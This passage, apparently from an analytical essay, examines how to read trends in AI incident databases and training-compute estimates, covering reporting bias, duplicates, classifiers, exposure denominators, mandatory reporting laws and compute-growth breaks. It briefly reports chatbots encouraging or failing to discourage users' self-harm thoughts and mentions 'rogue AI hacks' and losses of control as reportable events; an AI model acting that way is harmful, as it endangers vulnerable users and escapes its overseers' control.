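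The number of recorded incidents really has gone up, though the test can't separate more harm from more reporting or more use of AI. The totals don't support a "surge" in the stronger sense, often intended, that incidents are increasing faster than before. The count grew by 64% in 2023, 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Dividing the 2025 growth factor by the 2024 one gives 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.37 if incidents are independent. The data are compatible with steady exponential growth, but also with a considerable speed-up or slowdown. The four totals lie unusually close to a steady growth curve, which suggests that φ = 3 may be too high for annual data, although four points are too few to estimate it.

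The evidence for a real increase in the national-security category is weaker than its near-tripling suggests. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.003, but with φ = 3 the rise is no longer significant. The whole database also grew by 56% that year, so we would expect some increase. The category's share of the AI Index totals rose from 6.7% to 12.4%, and the z for that difference is 1.8. We can't be confident that incidents of this kind increased faster than incidents in general.

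### Clusters, small categories and start dates

The AIID's quarterly batches show how a cluster can create a statistically significant rise. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and the next roundup lists 108. Judging by the entry numbering, the editors added 109 from February to April 2026 and then 148 in the following three months. The rise from 109 to 148 gives a z of 2.4, enough to reject a constant Poisson rate.

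The roundup for May to July 2026 explains part of the jump. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards to find earlier cases. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and without them z falls to 1.5. The batch also includes a group of robotaxi incidents, several of them from 2025, and a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurred. Removing clusters from only the latest batch would bias the comparison if earlier batches had clusters too, so it is better to keep every entry and use a larger variance, which gives z = 1.4 when φ = 3.

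Splitting incidents into small categories creates more opportunities for false alarms. The MIT tracker divides incidents into 24 subdomains. In 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%, compared with 19% for the four capability metrics discussed earlier. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) follows 14 themes, for which the chance is 51%. Small counts also make percentage changes misleading. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, one of the MIT tracker's seven broad domains, has never had more than three incidents in a year, so an increase from one to three could accurately be reported as a tripling.

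Classification errors also matter more in small categories. Ten misclassified incidents could double a category of ten but would hardly affect a total of 362. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that its language model's classifications match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' classifications match each other, but it describes the resulting trends as indicative and in need of further analysis.

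The choice of start date can also produce a misleading rise. Suppose a series has a constant mean of 100 and a variance of 300. The lowest of five years will average about 80, so an analyst who compares an ordinary new year with that low point will typically find a rise of about 25%. In the AIID's batches, the number of new entries rose by only 8% from August–October 2025 to February–April 2026 (z = 0.6), but extending the comparison by one quarter gives a rise of 47% (z = 3.0). In the OECD series, a chart that starts at the January 2026 peak is likely to show a misleading decline.

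Using the whole series avoids most of this problem. Poisson or negative binomial regression fits a growth rate to all the periods, so no single low or high year determines the result.

### Zero events

The most serious incidents may be so rare that the count is zero, but this doesn't mean the risk is zero. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

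In the simulated network intrusion described earlier, three models failed all 35 of their attempts. By the rule of three, their true success rate could still have been as high as 8.6%. Showing that a type of failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The runs also have to be independent and similar to real use, because repeating one easy task 30,000 times would reveal very little about harder ones.

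The rule also works for periods of time. Five years without a certain kind of disaster are compatible with a rate of up to 3/5, or 0.6 a year. The first such disaster isn't strong evidence of a rising rate either. If the rate is constant, a single event in an 11-year record has a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of falling in the last year.

### What the record of wars shows about rare, severe events

An incident count gives every event the same weight. The OECD monitor has one entry for a romance-scam syndicate in Taiwan that used AI to change voices and defrauded over 20,000 people, and the AIID has one for a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago. Adding up victims or financial losses would reflect severity, but if a few events cause most of the harm, the total depends mainly on whether one of them happened to occur that year.

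Wars are a well-studied example of this problem. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing was compatible with a Poisson process. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. Among the larger wars, the probability of a given size x was proportional to x^(−1.53). This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which about 30% of wars above any given size are at least ten times that size. Because the exponent is below 2, the theoretical mean is infinite, so the average severity does not converge as the record gets longer.

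Many scholars believe that war became less common after 1945, a period they call the long peace. Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which is the top quarter of wars by deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the rate had stayed constant, we would expect 8.5 of the 24 large wars to fall in the later period, and we would see five or fewer there about 10% of the time.

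This simple test overstates the evidence for the long peace, because people noticed the quiet period after it had begun and compared it with the violent decades just before. Clauset therefore simulated many histories in which the risk of large wars never changed, keeping the real dates of the wars but drawing their sizes at random from the historical record. Of these histories, 62% had a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and 11% had a run as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars in 27 years or less. The decline could be real, but the record doesn't rule out an unchanging risk. The same model gives a 43% chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years.

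*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, reaches a similar conclusion, citing research which found that the gaps between major conflicts are so long that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically significant.

Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to count as a trend. If large wars continued at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years, the peace would have to last about another 100 years from 2003. Clauset's original 2018 study gave a range of 100 to 140 years. Even if no large war broke out after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

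## Separating more harm from more reporting and more use

To find out why an incident count rose, we can write the expected count as a product of three factors:

expected count = exposure × harm rate × chance of recording

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which a harm could have happened, and the harm rate is the number of harms per unit of use. In this invented example, all three factors change:

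| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 250 million | ×2.5 |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 6.4 | ×0.64 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,600 | ×1.6 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 12.5% | ×1.25 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | ×2 |

Recorded incidents can double in a year when use and reporting both grow, even if total harm rises by only 60% and each use becomes 36% less harmful. They would also double if use and reporting stayed the same and each use became twice as harmful, so the count alone can't distinguish the two cases.

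*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* examines conversations in which Americans seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. From OpenAI's figures and web traffic data, the study estimates that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while all such support-seeking conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

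The estimated fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of how its own models respond in difficult conversations. The estimated number of conversations appears in both the harm and the exposure figures, so most errors in it cancel. If the test results don't carry over to ordinary conversations or to other companies' chatbots, the estimated improvement could be wrong. The study gives a 59% probability that use rose and harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose, leaving the remaining 31% unclassified.

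### From harm to database entry

An incident has to pass several filters before it appears in a database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database and be accepted as within scope. If these six filters are independent and each lets through 70% of incidents, the database will contain 12% of them. If each lets through 75%, it will contain 18%. That small improvement at each stage raises the count by 51%, almost as much as the AIID's total grew in 2025.

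Incidents enter the AI Incident Database (AIID) mainly through press coverage. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), AIID editor Daniel Atherton attributes part of the rise in incidents to greater media scrutiny. The database can also add to that scrutiny. In early 2026, Atherton wrote on its blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study".

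Somebody then has to submit the article. By spring 2026, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, so the count could change noticeably if a few people gained or lost interest.

Editors also decide how to count repeated failures. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to file a new case as a "variant" when the same system causes a similar harm for the same reason. Filing more cases as variants or getting better at merging duplicates would lower the incident count without any change in harm. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) tests software that compares a new report with existing incidents and ranks the likely matches.

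Duplicates can greatly inflate incident counts. In the self-harm study, the OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### The AIID's 2022 dip

The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute the drop to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. The three were students at George Washington University, and the AIID published their analysis, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, on its blog.

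The dip makes 2022 a poor starting point. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use of AI have risen eightfold since 2022, but some of that rise may come from data collection recovering. The dip also weakens the earlier finding of steady yearly growth of 64%, 56% and 55%. If full collection would have found 120 incidents in 2022 instead of 91, growth in 2023 would have been only 24% instead of 64%, and would then seem to speed up in 2024.

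### Why the latest months look low

Many incidents enter a database months after they happen. If a chart plots them by the date they happened, the counts for the latest months are incomplete and will seem to show a decline.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* fitted a statistical distribution to reporting delays for incidents with autonomous vehicles. The fitted parameters imply that about 59% of incidents are reported within 30 days, 74% within 90 days, 82% within 180 days and 88% within a year. If 100 incidents happened every month, a chart would show about 59 for a month that ended 30 days ago and 88 for the same month a year earlier.

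The standard correction, called nowcasting, divides each recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now, so 59/0.59 gives 100 again. It also magnifies chance variation, making the standard error of that estimate about 13 instead of 10. Nowcasting works only if reporting delays stay the same. Delays differ between types of incident (the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 is one day), and they change when editors search for old cases, as they did in Kosovo.

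Analysts can avoid most of this by comparing each year's total as it stood at the same point after the year ended, such as three months later.

### Sorting incidents with a language model

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the two steps in which the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model. The model first summarises the incident from its reports, lists the harms and assigns risk categories. In a separate request, it then rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

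MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal check. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a consensus label for each. The researchers compared these labels with those of eight language models. Several models matched the consensus on severity, cause and broad risk domain at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications.

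This is only weak evidence that the tracker is accurate. The two reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it is an easy standard to match. With ten incidents, a model that got eight right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%. The researchers also tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. They acknowledge that the sample is small and plan a larger study with some incidents held back. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, voluntary reporting also biases its sample.

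A new classifier can create a trend by itself. Suppose a database adds 400 incidents every year, and 40 of them involve fraud. The old classifier finds 80% of the fraud cases and wrongly labels 2% of the others as fraud, for a total of about 39. The new classifier finds 90% but wrongly labels 5% of the others, for a total of 54. Switching classifiers from one year to the next would make fraud appear to rise by 38%.

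The tracker's researchers plan to reclassify the whole database with a new model and new instructions. This is the right approach because it applies the same classifier to every year, but the new totals won't be comparable with charts saved from the old version. Keeping a fixed set of incidents with human labels would also show how much each new model changes the results. Using several models can reveal which categories are hard to measure. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models classify 6,639 incidents and marked their disagreements. It describes its counts for social harms as based on weaker measurement than its counts for security problems.

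### Choosing a denominator

Dividing incidents by use corrects for growing exposure only if the measure of use fits the harm. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. If we assume steady growth within each year, the average number of users rose about 2.6-fold from 2024 to 2025, while AIID incidents rose by 55%. Incidents per ChatGPT user therefore fell by about 40%.

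That calculation is a poor measure of safety, because most incidents in the database don't involve ChatGPT. Booth reports that deepfake videos have been involved in more incidents since 2023 than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. In more than a third of incidents since then, nobody knows which company developed the AI.

Dividing incidents by the number of users also doesn't account for changes in how much each person uses AI. Dividing by the number of queries would, but a request for a recipe doesn't carry the same risk as a long conversation about self-harm, and an agent may take hundreds of actions after a single query. For tools such as hiring software, the number of deployments works well, provided we know how many people each deployment affects.

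Distance driven is a good measure of use for autonomous vehicles. Waymo, the robotaxi company, announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and over 200 million in February 2026. If its crash rate had never changed, about half of all its crashes up to February 2026 would have happened in those seven months. But the incident count and the mileage can cover different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides 39 AIID incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California to get 1.67 per million miles, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

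Exposure is even harder to measure for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't report how often they try. The same study measures exposure to deepfakes by the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. This gives some indication of interest in the tools, but little of how many fakes people make or how many victims see them. *A pragmatic classification framework* could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Harms to society, such as a recommendation system that spreads false claims about an election, may have no natural unit of exposure.

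Dividing incidents by a good measure of AI use doesn't correct for changes in how likely each incident is to be recorded. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of incidents with AI use, notes that public attention brings in more reports, while journalists may lose interest as AI becomes routine. That loss of interest would make AI seem safer per use even if it weren't. Company figures on banned accounts also depend on how hard the company looks for misuse.

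### Methods from disease surveillance

Health agencies also have to find trends in incomplete reports, and one way they do this is to follow a fixed group of sources, such as the same clinics every flu season. The clinics miss most cases, but if they miss a similar share each year, the trend can still be right. For AI, analysts could search reports from the same newspapers, courts and hospitals in the same way each year.

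California's vehicle regulator requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID) from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays raised it to no more than 0.20. The two series cover different events, and the AIID had fewer than one incident in a typical month, so chance alone would keep the correlation low. But they also moved in opposite directions after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023. Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero, while the AIID series rose because of the press coverage.

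The study also found that incidents per million miles declined from December 2020 to November 2024. It suggests that more driving, not greater risk, explains the number of incidents. The decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with a constant or slightly rising rate.

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents every database missed. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If two databases contain n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m of them, the estimated total is

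N = n₁n₂/m

Suppose database A has 300 incidents, database B has 200, and 60 are in both. A contains 30% of B's incidents, so it probably contains about 30% of all incidents, which puts the total at about 1,000. If the next year's figures are 450, 300 and 135, the estimated total is still 1,000. A's count has grown by half only because it now contains 45% of incidents, up from 30%.

The method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. This isn't true of AI databases, because they all rely heavily on the news. Famous cases appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Missed matches make the estimate too high. If an analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents in the first year, the estimate would rise to 1,500. A third database helps measure the dependence between the other two, but no combination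 of news-based lists can reveal harms that journalists have no chance of seeing.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents, though much of the groundwork exists. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the AIID, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, and merged the duplicates. They found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them only in the OECD's monitor. To estimate a trend, somebody would need to publish the overlaps between the databases for each year.

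Comparing growth across categories can cancel out changes in press attention that affect them all equally. If fraud incidents rise from 50 to 100 and privacy incidents from 40 to 60, fraud has risen by a third relative to privacy. This comparison has a larger error than the trend in one category because it uses four counts instead of two. Even if all incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the relative change runs from a fall of about 20% to more than a doubling.

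Booth reports that in 2025, incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell, while incidents involving people's interactions with AI, including delusions linked to chatbots, increased. A general rise in press interest can't explain both changes, but journalists may have moved from one subject to the other. Comparing categories therefore works best when the same reporters cover them in the same way.

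A statistical model can also include a measure of public attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adjusted data on 296 deepfake incidents for Google searches and the popularity of deepfake software. The adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023. The early date therefore depends heavily on the adjustments. Searches are also an imperfect control, because a real wave of deepfakes would make people search for them, so adjusting for searches could hide part of the increase in harm.

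The study concludes that experts should combine these statistics with knowledge of each industry. Its own experts used the AIID's incidents to identify Cruise's arrival and departure, but they already knew the industry's history. In a fairer test, experts would judge new data before the official figures come out. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a presentation by the AIID's director to an American government workshop, proposed building nowcasting measures, which would make such a test possible.

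### When reporting becomes mandatory

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. ComplexDiscovery reports that the office's full enforcement role was due to begin on 2 August 2026, despite amendments that delayed other parts of the law.

A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) moves the main obligations for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, and DLA Piper gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The reporting duty is in another chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so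 it will probably have little effect before the new dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the AI Office will receive some serious-incident reports directly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only a few developers of the most advanced models to report catastrophic harms, certain security breaches and losses of control. A narrow definition can leave important events out of the count. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI. The rules may also change soon. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and the state released its next steps in November.

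When a reporting duty takes effect, the recorded count will jump even if nothing else changes. If 1,000 harms happen each year and the share recorded rises from 10% to 60%, the count goes from 100 to 600. The jump could be large, since companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to financial filings. Reporting may keep rising for several years as companies learn the rules, which would look like a steeper trend instead of a single jump.

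An overlap period lets analysts join the two series. Suppose a voluntary database records 100 incidents in the first year and 120 in the second. A mandatory system starts in the second year and records 600 incidents that year and 660 in the third. In the second year, the new count is five times the old one. Multiplying the first year's count by five gives a joined series of 500, 600 and 660, instead of an apparent jump from 100 to 600. If the counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the factor of five is about 4.1 to 6.1.

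The factor should be calculated separately for each type of harm, because a legal duty may multiply reports of security breaches but hardly affect reports of scams. The factor also has to be reasonably stable, and the California vehicle data suggest that it may not be stable from month to month. A longer overlap would help, provided the voluntary database kept its old methods and left out incidents it learned of only through the new law. Regulators would also have to publish their counts. *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that neither the EU law nor SB 53 requires incident reports to be made public.

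## Trends and breaks in training compute

Training compute has a more natural unit than a capability score, because growth from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations is always tenfold. But outsiders usually have to estimate the number of operations, which they do in two main ways.

### Estimating a training run

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

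Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 30% to 50% in a large run. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 using about 2,500 chip-days. Each chip had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, so with an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

The other method uses the size of the model and its training data:

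training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The first transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The formula is too high here mainly because it includes tables of word values that the model looks up without doing much arithmetic.

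Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. It sorts its estimates into three classes, with 90% intervals that span a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. GPT-4 is in the least certain class because its running time and hardware come from second-hand reports. In that class, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations has a 90% interval of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶.

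### The same error over one year and over ten

If training compute grows fivefold a year, and the first estimate in a T-year series is correct but the last is k times the true value, the measured growth is 5 × k^(1/T) per year.

| Length of series | Last estimate 2× too low | 2× too high | 3× too low | 3× too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5× | 10× | 1.7× | 15× |
| 3 years | 4.0× | 6.3× | 3.5× | 7.2× |
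| 10 years | 4.7× | 5.4× | 4.5× | 5.6× |

A threefold error in a compute estimate leaves the growth rate over ten years roughly right, but over one year it can make steady growth look like a stall or an explosion. Fitting a line through many models averages out some of the error, but growth rates over short periods remain uncertain. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the 27 months after February 2022, the estimate was similar, at 4.4, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8.

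### From one trend to three eras

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI based the trend on only 15 results. According to the original caption, reproduced by AI Impacts, it chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and disclosed enough information to estimate it.

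Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Growth did slow. At the 2018 rate, record training compute would have reached Grok 4's level by about the start of 2021, more than four years before xAI released the model in July 2025.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. A system counted as a milestone if it had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important improvement on the best previous result or a notable practical use. For systems from 2020 onwards, the choice was more subjective. The main results were:

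| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, without the largest systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

There is strong evidence that the growth rate of training compute changed around 2010. Based on the published intervals, the slopes before and after the change, on a log scale, differ by more than ten standard errors, far above the three or so needed when an analyst searches for the date. This calculation treats the systems as independent, but the margin is large. The exact date is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of deep learning, and starting the later trend in 2012 instead hardly changes its doubling time.

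Their data also explain most of the disagreement with OpenAI. From September 2012 to December 2017, close to OpenAI's period, the doubling time across 31 systems is 3.7 months. It is 4.5 months for the following four years, but 5.7 months for the two periods combined, which is slower than either alone. This happens because the first period's trend line ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second's starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. The first period ends just after several enormous game-playing systems, which tilt its line upwards, so the drop doesn't mean that ordinary training runs suddenly shrank at the end of 2017. OpenAI's figure was a reasonable description of the period it covered, but that period happened to end at a peak.

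### Was there a separate large-scale trend?

Sevilla and colleagues proposed that AlphaGo began a new trend in late 2015, as large companies started paying for much bigger training runs. They first picked out the systems in this trend by eye, then found a cut-off that reproduced their selection, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average log training compute for systems of about the same age.

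Selecting the systems above the cut-off could produce such a group from a single trend. In a bell curve, 22% of values lie above that cut-off, so about 19 of the 83 systems since 2016 should qualify, and 20 did. A distinct group of large systems should also have a gap below it, but 12 systems lie between 0.54 and 0.76 standard deviations, about twice the number expected from a bell curve. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that more than a dozen systems could reasonably go on either side of the cut-off.

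The evidence for a different slope is also weak. After 2016, training compute doubled every 10.7 months for the large systems and every 5.9 months for the others, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. That isn't much for a split made after seeing the data, and Sevilla and colleagues note that noise could explain the slower growth.

A level shift has more support, at least among record-setting systems. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two largest outliers, record training compute doubled every 7.2 months before 2016 and every 7.5 months afterwards. The later trend line starts about 300 times higher than the earlier one ends. But there are only seven systems before the jump and nine after it, so the two slopes could still be quite different.

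By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 estimates for models since 2010, up from 98. It had also replaced the cut-off with a simpler definition, which counted a model as frontier if it was one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For these models, a line with a break fitted much better than a straight one, lowering BIC by at least 19. The break was a slowdown in about 2018, with plausible dates from late 2016 to mid-2019.

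The evidence for an additional jump depends on the same two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With them included, a model with a jump has a BIC 6.3 lower than one with only a bend. Without them, the bend-only model has a BIC 1.7 lower. For the full set of notable AI models, a straight line has the lowest BIC. I think the most likely explanation is that a few companies spent far more than usual on a few game-playing systems, which raised the record early. The separate slope probably results from selection.

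### How definitions change the growth rate

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis contains several answers to the question of how fast compute was growing:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Large-scale models, 2022 definition | 2010 to 2024 | 3.7× | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
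| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo outliers | since 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo outliers | since 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | since June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | since mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The second and third rows use the same database and years, but their intervals don't overlap. Over ten years, compute growing 5.3 times a year would increase 36 times as much as compute growing 3.7 times a year. The intervals account for uncertainty about which models are in the sample, but not for the choice of definition. Training compute for language models grew fastest because they started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020, so extending that trend would have treated a temporary growth rate as permanent.

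A single comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4 can't rule out any of the three growth rates below, because all three give forecasts within the 90% interval for GPT-4's compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Growth of four times a year, in the middle of the table, gives roughly 10²⁵ for GPT-4, close to the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. The 2022 paper's large-scale rate of 2.3 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's 2018 rate gives 3 × 10²⁶.

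### Growth in 2026

The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is a factor of four to six, or a doubling about every 4.6 to 6 months.

This is an average over six years and could hide a recent change. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations also suggests that the largest runs may be growing more slowly.

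A similar gap has misled people before. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, as Sevilla and colleagues recount. GPT-4 then appears to have used tens of times as much compute as GPT-3. The pause was real, but much of it came from comparing later systems with AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its time.

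Growth in training compute will probably slow somewhat, because companies have achieved it partly by running training for longer, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates growth of 4.8 times a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6), but only 3.2 times (2.3 to 4.3) with the length of a run held fixed.

If annual growth in training compute fell from 4.8x to 3.2x, the change would take years to detect from training compute estimates. If we knew the old rate exactly, and ten frontier models a year scattered around the trend only because of estimation error, detecting the fall with 80% power would take about three years when each estimate's 90% interval spans a factor of three in either direction. With a factor of ten, it would take almost five years. Shocks with lasting effects on compute would make detection take longer.

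### Undisclosed runs

The chance that an AI training run is disclosed depends on the company, the date and the size of the run, so missing data can distort a trend more than if every run were equally likely to be missing. Epoch AI notes that smaller models are less likely to count as notable or have public documentation. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their largest runs secret. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible causes of the slowdown they found.

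If the true record for training compute grows fivefold a year and companies suddenly stop publishing details of any run larger than a fifth of the record, the known record will stay flat for a year and then resume its old growth rate. If secrecy instead deepens, so that the known record falls behind by a further factor of 1.5 each year, the known record will grow only 3.3-fold a year. No test on the known runs could distinguish this deepening secrecy from a real slowdown.

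Filling the gaps can bias the trend the other way. When Epoch AI lacks other information, it can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using models whose compute is known. Its figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus comes from this method. If a company improves its training enough to get the same scores with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch AI reduces this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. But a faster rise in benchmark scores will still tend to produce a faster rise in inferred compute, so agreement between the two isn't independent evidence of a speed-up.

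Even if companies disclosed everything, researchers would still have to decide what to count. Sevilla and colleagues included only the final training run, leaving out failed attempts and experiments. A company can spend more on research while its largest run stays the same size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A result like that gives a company reason to use its compute elsewhere, even if it could afford a bigger run.

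### Chips, data centres and spending

Public companies report their revenue every quarter, whether it rose or fell, which avoids many of these gaps. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by splitting the company's AI revenue among chip types and dividing each share by that chip's estimated price. Its estimate for Blackwell chips through October 2025 was about 15% below the number Nvidia's chief executive gave. A 15% error in one year's total would change a growth factor of 2.5 to about 2.1 or 2.9, a much smaller change than a threefold error in a training estimate would cause.

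Chip sales are quite good evidence that growth in AI computing power slowed after 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The evidence of a further slowdown since then is weak, as noted earlier, and Epoch AI adds that Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its next generation of chips. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so a total that adds each designer as its data begin would overstate growth.

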